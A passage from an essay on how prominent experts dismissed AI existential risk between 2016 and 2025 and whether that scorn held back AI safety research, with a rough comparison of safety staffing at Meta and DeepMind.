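Prominent experts kept dismissing existential risk throughout these years. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the real harms came from what companies were already doing. That June the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday, arguing that such talk served technology companies and hindered regulation of present harms. In October Ng accused large companies of spreading fear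 of extinction to win rules that would hurt their competitors. In 2025 "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued more carefully against basing policy on superintelligence.

A field can grow despite public dismissal. Safety papers at the leading conferences rose eightfold in the two years after *Nature*'s editorial, even though *Nature* has far more authority among scientists than the websites that carried Ng's and Etzioni's remarks in the 2010s.

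Expert scorn may do more harm when nobody eminent disagrees. A student who heard Ng's joke about Mars in 2016 could point to Russell, but many deep learning researchers considered him out of date. By 2023, a student could answer LeCun's scorn by pointing to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared his Turing Award. Earlier critics had also said that the alarm came from outsiders who did not understand AI, whereas in 2023 *Nature* and Ng said that it suited powerful companies. That criticism might make a student wary of a job at OpenAI, but it is no reason to avoid studying safety at a university.

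Meta and DeepMind offer a crude comparison. LeCun, a famous sceptic, was a senior AI scientist at Meta from 2013 until late 2025, while DeepMind's founders had worried about the danger since 2010. Meta had five technical safety staff on the 2025 list, in a team that began only that year, compared with 30 at DeepMind. A gap like this would be expected if a leader's scorn discouraged safety work, but it could also have other causes. DeepMind had attracted worried researchers from the start, and LeCun may have suited Meta because the company already shared his outlook.
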